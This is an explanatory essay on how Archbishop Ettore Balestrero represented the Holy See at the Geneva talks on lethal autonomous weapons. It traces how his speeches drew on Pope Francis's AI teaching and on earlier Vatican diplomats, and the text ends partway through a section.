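# Archbishop Ettore Balestrero and Pope Francis's teaching on AI weapons at the Geneva talks

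## Who is Balestrero, and how does the Holy See take part in the Geneva weapons talks?

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero is an Italian diplomat who has represented the Holy See at the United Nations in Geneva since 2023. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, and it joins treaties and sends ambassadors much as a state does. Balestrero speaks for it in the international talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

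The talks coincided with a series of papal teachings on artificial intelligence. Pope Francis devoted his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace to AI, spoke about it to the G7 leaders in June 2024, and approved a long Vatican note on it, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. All three texts touch on autonomous weapons. Francis died in April 2025, and his successor, Leo XIV, inherited both this teaching and Balestrero as envoy in Geneva. It is hard to judge how much Balestrero's speeches drew on Francis's teaching, because Vatican envoys had been talking about these weapons in Geneva for years before Francis wrote on AI, and an envoy does not choose the policy he presents.

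### The office

Francis appointed Balestrero, then 56, on 21 June 2023, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Appoints New Permanent Observer to the UN in Geneva* (2023). He had a decade of experience as a nuncio, or papal ambassador. UN Geneva's *New Permanent Observer of the Holy See Presents Letter of Nomination* (2023) lists his earlier posts as Colombia, from February 2013 to July 2018, and then the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where he was first head of mission and, from April 2019, nuncio. Both countries had lived through decades of armed conflict, though neither post was a disarmament job.

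Balestrero's title in Geneva is Permanent Observer, the Holy See's name for its representative to a UN office. Weapons are a small part of his responsibilities. When Leo XIV received him in June 2026, the Holy See Press Office's *Audiences* (2026) listed him as observer to the UN's Geneva office, its specialized agencies and the World Trade Organization, and as representative to the International Organization for Migration. He still held the post when governments met in November 2026 to decide the future of the LAWS talks. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat speaks of importance of 'preventive peace'* reports that he spoke as Permanent Observer at an evening event on 24 November, four days after that conference closed.

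### The weapons, and the trouble with defining them

One example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries has sold since the 1990s. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find enemy air-defence radars. The Harpy circles until its sensor detects the right type of radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes. The crew has chosen the area and the kind of target, but nobody selects the particular radar or approves the strike. The operator of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, watches a video feed and decides whether to fire.

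Whether the Harpy counts as a LAWS depends on the definition, and states have never agreed on a legal one. The closest they have come is a "characterization" worked out in Geneva. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The Harpy seems to fit, because a system still qualifies if a human set the target's parameters beforehand or if its users aim it at objects instead of people. But the draft also leaves room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so a government that owns such a weapon could later argue for excluding it.

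The definition of LAWS determines which weapons a ban would cover. If LAWS are only machines that operate with no human role at any stage, a government can support a ban without giving up any weapon it owns. If they are anything that fires without a fresh human decision, the ban could cover the automatic guns that navies use against incoming missiles. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that countries are already developing and using systems that can select targets and use force against them.

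States adopted a final version of the characterization on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that they had agreed the "basic elements" for defining the weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis from EJIL: Talk!, has a more doubtful subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?" The doubt is reasonable because the experts recommended their text to governments "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which falls well short of fixing a definition in law.

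### How the convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in Geneva in 1980 that now has 128 parties. The main text provides a framework, and five protocols contain the bans and limits. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left by wars.

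Each party chooses which protocols to accept, so membership varies. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists 121 parties to the first protocol and 99 to the fifth. A sixth protocol, on LAWS, would likewise bind only the states that joined it. Policing is also weak. When China signed the convention in 1981, it complained that the text had no provision for supervising or verifying compliance.

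The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS in 2016, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Despite the group's name, it is a meeting of government delegations, who negotiate over the subject. In 2023 the parties gave it the job of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Those elements could end up in a legally binding instrument, such as a new protocol, or in a non-binding political declaration. Before the March 2025 session, the campaign group Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* pointed out that states had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

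The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and ran thirty days of formal meetings over the three years. At the second session of 2024 he put forward a rolling text, a working draft he had assembled from states' own proposals. Delegations argued over it paragraph by paragraph, and he revised it between rounds. He described this method to delegates in September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

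By December 2025 the draft would prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. It would also require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons' use, and it listed ways to secure that control, such as limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an operation. According to its opening lines, no part of the draft had reached consensus until all of it had.

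That warning reflects the consensus rule that governs the whole process, under which a decision stands only if no party objects. There is no vote, so a proposal can fail however large the majority behind it. After the August 2024 session, Varella (2024) wrote of "the minority rule" in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*. Austria's delegate made a similar complaint more politely in September 2026, saying that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. At the same meeting Russia's delegate, who could block a decision without persuading anyone else, saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

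Still, there is a serious argument for the consensus rule. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel are all parties to the CCW, and they stay in the talks in large part because decisions require consensus. A stricter treaty would not limit the main military powers' arsenals if they refused to join it. Disarmament experts have long disagreed about whether that is a good enough reason to accept a weak text, and the LAWS talks have not settled the dispute.

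The experts' group can only make recommendations. The parties set new mandates at annual meetings or at a Review Conference, a larger gathering that they hold every few years. The sixth Review Conference met in December 2021 and the seventh from 16 to 20 November 2026. Russia held up the first day of the seventh with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the end of the week, diplomats had failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

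### An observer at the UN, a party to the treaty

Balestrero's title suggests an onlooker, which is roughly right at the UN itself, where the Holy See has been an observer state since 6 April 1964. A General Assembly resolution of July 2004 allows it to join the general debate, reply to other speakers, circulate documents and co-sponsor drafts that mention it, but not to vote or put forward candidates. The Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* reproduces the resolution in full. The Vatican prefers observer status, a choice that the Mission's *The Holy See Celebrates 54 Years as Permanent Observer* attributes mainly to a wish for "absolute neutrality" in specific political problems.

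The Holy See is, however, a party to the CCW. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* records that it acceded on 22 July 1997 and accepted the first three protocols. In a later declaration, made when it joined the fifth protocol, the Holy See (2005) wrote that it had also joined the fourth in 1997. It dated its accession to the convention to 16 June 1997, which may be when officials in Rome signed the paperwork, but the UN's date is the official one because the UN is the treaty's depositary.

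When Balestrero speaks in the LAWS talks, he therefore represents a full party with the same standing as France or Brazil. The consensus rule also gives the Holy See a veto in principle. The veto is of little use to the Holy See because it wants an agreement more than most delegations do, and blocking a weak text would leave no text at all.

The Holy See has no arsenal, and from the start it used its membership to ask for more than the treaty offered. In its 1997 declaration it called recent changes to the mines protocol "insufficient and inadequate" and said it was joining to support a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. In November 2005 Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Permanent Observer, told the parties that the Holy See was happy with the new fifth protocol but would have preferred a stronger one. He also repeated an appeal for a moratorium on the use of sub-munitions, the bomblets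 that cluster weapons scatter, while states studied them in the light of international humanitarian law.

All this happened years before Francis became pope in 2013. A Vatican diplomat who asks the CCW for a moratorium on a weapon is therefore following an established practice, regardless of what a pope has recently written.

### Whose words, and with what authority

A nuncio represents the pope but takes his instructions from the Secretariat of State, the department that runs Vatican diplomacy, and particularly from its section for relations with states. When the Holy See accepted an amendment to the CCW in December 2002, the Secretary for Relations with States in Rome signed the acceptance and attached an interpretation of one clause, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

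A formal statement in the talks thus expresses the Holy See's position, whoever reads it out. The Vatican does not publish the instructions behind such statements, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a given sentence came from Rome or from the mission's staff in Geneva. Speakers have more freedom on less formal occasions. At the November 2026 event, Balestrero seemed to give his own view of preventive peace, meaning practical steps that need not wait for agreement on everything, when he said, "I personally do not see it as the ultimate goal".

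The texts that such statements quote carry different weight within the Church. None of Francis's three texts on AI is an encyclical, a formal letter on doctrine or morals that ranks highest among the forms popes ordinarily use for teaching. The World Day of Peace message, part of a yearly series that Paul VI began in 1968, is the pope's own teaching in a lesser form. The G7 speech is also the pope's own, but he wrote it for a particular audience and occasion. *Antiqua et Nova* is the work of two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education. Francis approved it and ordered its publication, which gives it official standing but does not make it a papal document.

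The ranking is not strict. In *Lumen Gentium* (1964), the Second Vatican Council told Catholics to judge how firmly a pope means a teaching by the kind of document he uses, how often he repeats the teaching, and how he words it. A demand made in both a message and a speech can therefore carry more weight than it would in either alone. Catholics also have more room to disagree about a policy proposal, such as the timing of a treaty, than about the moral principle behind it.

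The rank of a papal document makes no legal difference to governments. Even an encyclical does not bind a state, whether or not most of its people are Catholic. In Geneva a papal text can only serve as an argument, and the December 2025 rolling text has few passages that moral arguments can draw on. It uses the word "ethical" once, in a phrase about "due regard for ethical considerations". It also repeats the Martens clause, an old formula from the law of war that keeps people not covered by any treaty under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers have argued since 1899 about how much that clause requires.

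## What did Pope Francis's texts say about AI and weapons?

Francis asked for more over time. In his World Day of Peace message of December 2023, he called for human oversight of weapons and a treaty on AI in general. In his G7 speech of June 2024, he told leaders to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). *Antiqua et Nova* repeated his concern and his call for a ban in January 2025 and added new arguments. Neither Francis nor *Antiqua et Nova* specified which weapons a ban should cover. The arguments for a ban are strong for some LAWS but incomplete for others.

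### Oversight first

Francis (2020), in *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Francis*, had already told the UN General Assembly that LAWS were changing warfare irreversibly, "detaching it further from human agency". He made the remark in a passage about declining cooperation between states, and did not ask for a ban on LAWS or any other specific measure. He was willing to back a weapons ban in that speech, though, since a few sentences later he urged support for the treaties on nuclear disarmament and prohibition.

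Francis's (2023) *Message of the Holy Father for the 57th World Day of Peace* is mostly about civilian matters such as disinformation, biased algorithms, jobs and schools. Weapons come up in the sixth of its eight sections, where he began with those that people operate by remote control. He wrote that distance had dulled the sense of the devastation they cause and of responsibility for using them. These weapons have human operators, so he evidently did not think a human operator was enough to make a weapon acceptable.

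Pope Francis argued that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) can never be morally responsible subjects, because the human capacity for moral judgement cannot be reduced to a program. He therefore considered it imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems".

Oversight is a modest demand. An officer who watches a LAWS on a screen and can call it back is overseeing it, even if the weapon picks its own targets, so a government could accept the whole passage and keep such a weapon. Francis called research in this field a "cause for grave ethical concern", but he did not ask anyone to stop it.

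Two sections later, Francis urged states to adopt a binding treaty regulating AI "in its many forms", which would encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones. He did not mention weapons there, and a general AI treaty can easily leave them out. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, excludes national defence from its scope. Anyone who cites the message as a papal call for a LAWS treaty is combining two separate passages.

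### The ban

Six months later Francis became the first pope to attend a G7 summit. He delivered a shorter version of the text he had prepared, and the Vatican published both (Francis, 2024). Reporters quoted the passage on weapons that day, so he seems to have included it in the speech.

In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) called it urgent to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". He said the first step was a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control" and added, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

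Francis went well beyond calling for oversight. He wanted states to ban the use of the weapons, but only to "reconsider" their development. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, by comparison, also forbids making and stockpiling them. He said the ban should come "ultimately," which seems to mean at the end of a process, with better human control in the meantime.

It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on that word, because the English is a translation from Italian. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, reported that Francis asked leaders to rethink the weapons "in order to ban their use", which makes the ban the purpose of the rethinking. Where the Vatican's translators wrote "proper" human control, ANSA wrote "meaningful human control", a stock phrase in the Geneva debate.

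Francis did not name a legal form for the ban either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that he did not explicitly repeat his call for an AI treaty, although he put the onus on politicians to act. That earlier call had not mentioned LAWS, so by the summer of 2024 he had asked for both an AI treaty and a LAWS ban without linking the two. Readers can reasonably infer that he wanted LAWS banned by treaty, since states normally ban weapons that way.

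Less than four weeks after the summit, Francis (2024) quoted the weapons passage in *Message of the Holy Father for the “AI Ethics for Peace” Meeting* and asked the participants in Hiroshima to remind the world of it. The Second Vatican Council treated repetition as a sign of a teaching's weight, and by that test his call for a ban was more than a passing remark to politicians.

### What the Vatican note added

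The Holy See's *Antiqua et Nova* has 117 paragraphs, six of them on war. Paragraph 100 combines the two earlier texts with small changes, taking the "grave ethical concern" from the peace message and the ban from the G7 speech. In 2023 Francis had applied the concern to research on lethal autonomous weapons systems, but *Antiqua et Nova* applies it to the weapons themselves. It also says that the pope "urgently called" for a prohibition on their use, omitting the word "ultimately" from the G7 speech. Francis approved the note, so he was presumably content with the firmer version, though his approval of such a long document is weak evidence that he considered each change in wording.

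A footnote to the same paragraph quotes a statement that the Holy See's mission in New York made to the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2024, two months before the G7 speech. The document therefore uses diplomats' words to support the pope's, as well as the reverse.

The note also has an argument about the decision to go to war. Catholic teaching allows war only in legitimate self-defence and as a last resort. In paragraph 99 the Holy See warned that autonomous weapons work against that principle by making war more "viable", and that they encourage an arms race. A government that risks no soldiers has less reason to keep negotiating. This argument has the advantage of not depending on who decides an individual strike. But it applies equally to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, so it is not a reason to ban LAWS in particular.

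Paragraph 101 is about existential risk, the possibility that a technology could end or permanently cripple humanity. It says there is only "a small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It notes that some AI researchers fear such technology could threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and says this danger deserves "serious attention".

The note does not explain why the step is small. A Harpy will not turn into a threat to the human species. The link is probably scale, because if weapons need no operators, a few people could launch many thousands of them. Together, those would be a weapon of mass destruction. The note conflates that risk with the one researchers usually worry about, which is that very capable AI systems will escape human control, whether or not anyone built them as weapons.

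The document did not dwell on this. Paragraph 102 called misuse by people with malicious intentions the "more immediate and pressing concern", and a footnote cited Francis's warning in the peace message about sophisticated weapons reaching terrorists. The discussion ended with a demand for the "highest levels of ethical scrutiny" for AI in armaments. That demand makes sense only if some military uses of AI can pass the scrutiny, so the Holy See wanted to prohibit the use of LAWS and examine other military uses of AI.

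### Choosing and deciding

The G7 speech is the only one of the three texts with a worked-out reason for the ban. Francis built it on a distinction between choosing and deciding. With one unstated premise added, the argument runs as follows:

1. A machine makes technical choices. It selects among possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference.
2. Only human beings decide. A decision demands a practical evaluation of what is at stake.
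3. Taking a human life requires a decision.
4. Therefore no machine's choice should settle whether a person dies.

Francis stated the first two premises. For the second, he drew on *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what to do in a particular situation when no rule settles it. Software can rank three vehicles by how closely they resemble a tank, but judging whether destroying a tank today is worth the danger to a nearby village takes practical wisdom. Francis came close to the third premise when he insisted that decision-making must stay with the human person even in "dramatic and urgent" situations.

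The distinction also explains why he wrote that no machine should "choose" to take a life. In his account, a machine can only choose, and for that reason it should not be allowed to kill.

The second premise is open to dispute, because some philosophers think that human deciding is itself a physical process of inference, which a machine might one day match. *Antiqua et Nova* itself refers to AI "making decisions" in paragraph 30, though a footnote explains that such terms are figurative. Its deeper claim, in paragraph 39, is that only a human being is a moral agent, someone who acts freely and answers for the consequences.

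However, very little of the weapons debate depends on this. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who has made the best-known case for autonomous weapons, agrees that such weapons have no moral agency. He and Francis could both accept that a human must make the decision to kill and still disagree about whether a human has made that decision when an autonomous weapon kills.

### A drone picks a vehicle

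Suppose a commander learns that enemy armoured vehicles are moving along a ten-kilometre stretch of road, believes few civilians are nearby, and judges the attack worth the risk to them. The commander gives a drone the vehicle's profile, confines it to that stretch for forty minutes, and launches it. The drone finds three vehicles that fit the profile. Its software selects the second, the clearest match, and the drone dives into it and kills the crew. Who decided to kill that crew?

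In Francis's terms, the commander made the decision by weighing military need against civilian danger, which is a practical evaluation. The drone then made a technical choice among three vehicles. Paragraph 46 of the note supports this reading. There the Holy See wrote that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated.

The American government reasons in much the same way. A Defense Department paper of March 2026, quoted in ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, says that human judgement over lethal force "does not require manual human control" of the weapon, only broader human involvement in deciding how, why, when and where to use it. By that standard, the G7 argument gives no reason to forbid the strike.

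Campaigners for a ban give the opposite answer. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people briefing paper* (2023) says the algorithm decides in place of a soldier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of IHL, argued in 2026 that the user of such a weapon does not know and cannot choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike, while the law requires human judgements about that particular context (ICRC, 2026). This is a fair answer to anyone who compares the drone to artillery, because a gunner may not know which vehicle a shell will hit but does choose where and when it lands.

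Suppose instead that the second vehicle has stopped beside a bus full of evacuees, or that its crew has climbed out with their hands up. The commander could not have known this, so he did not weigh it. Someone needed to judge whether to fire, but only the drone was there. Francis's argument applies to this case as it stands, because a technical choice has taken the place of a decision that nobody made. It applies even better to a drone that hunts for "armed men" over a city for a week.

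So the argument needs a further premise about how closely a human decision must be connected to the death that follows. One candidate comes from the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, which requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack. With that premise, the argument rules out the week over the city and probably allows the forty minutes on the road, if the commander has good reason to think nothing there will change. It leads to limits on area, duration and type of target, much like those in the rolling text.

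A complete ban requires a stricter principle, for example that a human must approve each target at the moment of the strike. Francis may well have believed this, since his words "no machine should ever choose" are absolute. But he did not argue for it, and his phrase "ever greater" human control suggests that control comes in degrees. He also did not discuss weapons that aim at objects. The Harpy homes in on a radar, and whether it thereby "chooses to take a life" depends on whether anyone is beside the antenna and whether the people who launched it could have known.

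The G7 speech also contains another argument for a ban, which may be the better one. Directly after the passage on weapons, Francis said that the good use of advanced AI will not be fully under the control of its users or even its programmers. If so, the commander cannot be sure that the drone will stay within what the commander decided. More human control would then be a worthwhile first step but could never be enough, which would explain why Francis ultimately wanted a ban. This argument applies to systems whose behaviour people cannot predict, so it has little force against an old machine with a fixed list of radar signals.

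The speech also gives a reason to worry about weapons that need human approval to strike. Francis described judges who use software to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend before they grant home confinement. The judge signs the order, but the program may in practice have "the last word". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target recommended by software is in the same position. Francis did not make this comparison himself, but if it holds, his argument also covers some systems that are not LAWS, because a human formally approves every strike.

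### Would a law-abiding robot be acceptable?

Arkin objects that focusing on who makes the decision neglects the people who are killed. With American army funding, he and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", software that checks a robot's intended attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks it if it breaks them. He argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that such robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It would not act out of fear or revenge. It also need not distort new information to fit its expectations, a habit he thought had contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

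He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

These figures show that human judgement in war is often bad, but Arkin acknowledged that they do not show a robot would behave any better. He listed telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" still to solve, and his prototype had run only in simulation. He was also more cautious about policy than his reputation suggests. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he called an outright ban premature and probably unenforceable, noting that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. Yet he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and held that a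 human must always bear responsibility for its use.

The Holy See had answered the objection long before the G7 speech. In May 2014 Archbishop Tomasi, then its envoy in Geneva, addressed the ethical governor by name at a CCW meeting of experts. Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* carries his text. He said that a program that let a weapon comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality, "even if possible, is not sufficient", because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the killing. He argued that decisions over life and death require compassion and insight, which nobody can program.

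Tomasi also doubted that machines could comply with the law at all, but he was wise not to base his case on that doubt. His main reply would hold even if Arkin's robots worked perfectly. An objection based on what robots cannot yet do has to be revised with every new model, and machine perception has improved enormously since 2014.

Tomasi and Arkin interpreted similar evidence in opposite ways. Tomasi appealed to studies suggesting that human beings are naturally averse to killing, and he valued the moments of mercy that result. Arkin cited an American study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement, a figure historians have since questioned. He took it as evidence of how hard it is to turn people into effective fighters. A robot with a governor would hold its fire when the rules required it, but it would not spare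 a lawful target out of pity, as a soldier sometimes does.

Tomasi also warned of an "accountability vacuum" in which nobody could be held responsible for a weapon's crimes. This seems to conflict with the later Vatican note, which says that users remain responsible for what they delegate. The two are compatible if the note describes who ought to be held responsible and Tomasi was describing what would happen in court. The note also acknowledges, in paragraph 44, that it becomes hard to determine who is responsible when an AI system produces a bad result. But a law that made the launching commander liable for everything the drone did would largely fill the vacuum without requiring a ban.

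The remaining claim, that compliance is not enough, could require accepting more civilian deaths. Suppose that soldiers taking a town would kill ten civilians, and robots with a working governor would kill six. Anyone who accepts Tomasi's reply must be prepared to send the soldiers. The Holy See can justify this only if people have a claim not to die by a machine's choice, and if that claim can outweigh saving lives. Neither Tomasi nor Francis argued for this in full. Francis supplied part of the argument at the G7, when he said that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes. Many people who are not Catholic would agree with that. He did not address the harder question of how many additional deaths such a duty could justify.

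## What did Balestrero take from Francis, and what came from earlier Vatican diplomats?

Balestrero took most of his moral argument from Francis and most of his practical requests from earlier Vatican diplomats. But several of the papal sentences he used had first appeared in speeches by Holy See diplomats in Geneva. Fox News reported that his August 2024 speech "borrowed heavily" from Francis, which is true of the quotations but much less true of what he asked governments to do.

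Balestrero addressed the GGE on 4 March and 26 August 2024. The March speech followed the peace message closely. Merlo's *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) quotes its main passages in English, and Periódico Avenida (2024) carries a longer Vatican News account in Spanish. The August text, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (2024), has five footnotes. Three cite the G7 address, and one cites a working paper that the Holy See submitted to the sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The last cites *Laudato Si'*, Francis's encyclical on the environment, for a closing remark that technical progress needs matching progress in responsibility.

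Balestrero could draw on many statements by earlier Vatican diplomats. In 2013 Archbishop Silvano Tomasi raised "questions of grave ethical concern" about LAWS and drones (*Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*). By April 2016 his successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, was asking for a ban. *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2017) collects the mission's papers and speeches from those years. In August 2021 the mission issued a statement on drone swarms (Catholic Review, 2021). That December Msgr. John Putzer, the mission's chargé d'affaires, presented the Holy See's position to the Review Conference (Zengarini, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*). Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu spoke for the Holy See in March 2023, a few months before Balestrero's appointment. The Catholic bishops of England and Wales (CBCEW) quote Nwachukwu,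 Jurkovič and the 2021 working paper in *The Church’s call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*.

| Balestrero's claim | Speech | Papal source | Earlier Geneva source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on LAWS is a cause for grave ethical concern | March | Peace message | Tomasi, 2013 |
| LAWS cannot be morally responsible | Both | Peace message | Jurkovič, 2018 |
| Algorithms cannot reproduce human moral judgement | Both | Peace message, in similar words | Tomasi, 2014; working paper, 2021 |
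| Weapons need adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight | March | Peace message | Working paper, 2021 |
| Machines cannot think, feel, decide or answer for their actions | March | None | Working paper, 2021 |
| Hidden bias may lead a weapon to the wrong target | March | None on weapons | Mission statement, August 2021 |
| States should ban the use of LAWS | August | G7 address | Mission paper, 2015; Jurkovič, 2016 and 2018 |
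| Machines choose, but only humans decide | August | G7 address | In part: working paper, 2021 |
| States should agree a moratorium while they negotiate a treaty | August | None | Putzer, 2021 |
| Battlefields have become testing grounds for new weapons | August | None | Nwachukwu, 2023 |

### The history of the shared wording

In May 2014 Tomasi told the CCW's meeting of experts that people's ability to reason morally is "more than simply a collection of algorithms", according to the text Vatican Radio published. In December 2016 Jurkovič described the human person as "uniquely suited" to moral reasoning (Vatican Radio, 2016). Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024) quotes the Holy See's 2021 version, which is nearly word for word what Francis published two years later and too close to be a coincidence. Francis wrote that the "unique human capacity"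 for moral judgement is "more than a complex collection of algorithms".

The demand for oversight is even easier to trace. In December 2021 Putzer called it imperative to ensure "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". In September 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, made the same demand at the UN General Assembly, but with "oversight of" in place of "supervision over", as The Independent reported. Ten weeks later Francis signed the peace message, which repeated Gallagher's version word for word.

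Popes have help writing long messages, and whoever drafted the passage on weapons probably started from the Holy See's existing position. Officials in Rome instruct the Geneva mission and may have written the 2021 paper themselves, so the words did not necessarily originate with the staff in Geneva.

In the early years, at least, the diplomats had no papal text on LAWS to quote. Alice de La Rochefoucauld, who directed the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, introduced the documents in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. She wrote that Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on public life, had not yet addressed these weapons specifically, though its general principles answered most of the questions. Once Francis had written on the subject, the diplomats quoted him and were quoted in turn. The Holy See's mission in New York used his peace message in its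 *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024), and *Antiqua et Nova* then quoted that statement in a footnote.

For the sentence about moral judgement in his August speech, Balestrero cited the 2021 working paper and not the pope, perhaps because the paper is an official CCW document that any delegate can look up. He also changed the claim. Tomasi and Francis had said that moral judgement is more than algorithms, which is a claim about what judgement is. Balestrero said that no set of algorithms, "no matter how complex", can replicate it, which sounds more like a prediction about technology. If software one day gave the same answers as experienced military lawyers in blind tests, an opponent could say that it had replicated their judgement. Those tests would not refute Tomasi's version, because it does not depend on how well a machine performs.

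### Deciding, before the G7 speech

Balestrero quoted Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding at length in August. He had already made part of this point in March, three months before the G7 summit, when he said that machines only carry out instructions and simulate human behaviour, so it is wrong to say that they "decide" or "judge" (Periódico Avenida has the fullest version of the passage). The Holy See had written in 2021 that a weapon cannot truly "think, feel, decide or be accountable" (quoted by CBCEW).

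Some of the philosophy goes back further, to a paper on the ethics of LAWS that the mission circulated in April 2015 and that *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* reprints. One of the paper's seven ethical points concerns prudence, or practical wisdom, which the mission traced to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas and which Francis later invoked at the G7. The mission argued that a judge does more than apply rules mechanically, and must sometimes break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit. Nobody knows how to program a system to break its own rules at the right moments. Francis also discussed judges, but to make a different point. The overlap on prudence is weaker evidence of borrowing than the shared sentences, since almost any Catholic philosopher would turn to Aristotle and Aquinas here.

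Earlier Vatican diplomats had mostly listed what machines cannot do. Francis added a useful word, "choose", for what they can do. A delegate can then accept that a drone chooses targets very well and still hold that it does not make decisions.

Crux misquoted Balestrero as saying that no machine should ever "make the decision" to take a human life. His speech uses Francis's word, "choose". Francis held that machines cannot make decisions at all, so the misquoted sentence forbids something he considered impossible.

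### The moratorium

In August Balestrero said it was of the "utmost urgency" to agree on a legally binding instrument and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium on developing and using LAWS. Francis had not called for a moratorium in either the peace message or the G7 address. Aleteia's *Holy See calls on UN to end AI weapons development* mistakenly attributed the moratorium call to Francis's G7 speech. The mistake is understandable because Balestrero quoted the pope's call for a ban in one paragraph and made his own request in the next.

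Putzer had made the same request more than two and a half years earlier, in December 2021, just after the GGE failed to agree on a way forward. Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, asked world leaders for a similar pause in September 2023. A moratorium was therefore settled Vatican policy, even though Francis had not included it in his own texts on AI.

The moratorium also differs from the ban that Francis wanted, which covered the use of LAWS but not their development. A moratorium would immediately halt development too, but only until the negotiations ended. Vatican diplomats had earlier asked for more than either. In April 2016 Jurkovič argued for prohibiting both development and use, and in November 2018 he asked the CCW's parties for a "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit LAWS, according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018).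 When Francis called for a ban in 2024, he was backing a position his envoys had held for at least eight years.

By then this was much harder to ask for. In 2014 Tomasi wanted states to act before the technology spread, as they had with blinding lasers, and he thought complex autonomous weapons were probably out of reach for smaller states. In March 2023 Nwachukwu said that conflicts were becoming "playgrounds" for testing new weapons, and pointed to kamikaze and swarm drones. Balestrero mentioned the same kinds of drones in March 2024 and spoke of "testing grounds" in August. He named no war, but Crux connected the remark to Ukraine, where drones still needed a person to lock on to a target, though companies were steadily reducing that need. A country fighting with such weapons gives up a great deal if it stops developing them. Balestrero did not explain why it should stop, or how anyone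 would check that its programmers had done so.

Balestrero left out another of the delegation's ideas from 2021. Putzer had proposed an international organisation for AI that would promote "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses" and secure every state's right to take part. The wording closely follows Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises access to civilian nuclear technology. The reasoning was presumably similar, that states will give up a weapon more readily if they are sure of getting the civilian benefits. Gallagher raised the idea again in 2023. Leaving it out of a GGE speech was sensible, since the group's mandate covers only weapons.

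### Turning moral claims into requests

Negotiators could make little use of moral claims such as Francis's statement that a machine remains a machine. Balestrero had to turn these claims into proposals the chair could write into a draft, and he did this mainly by sorting the weapons into those that states should prohibit and those they should restrict.

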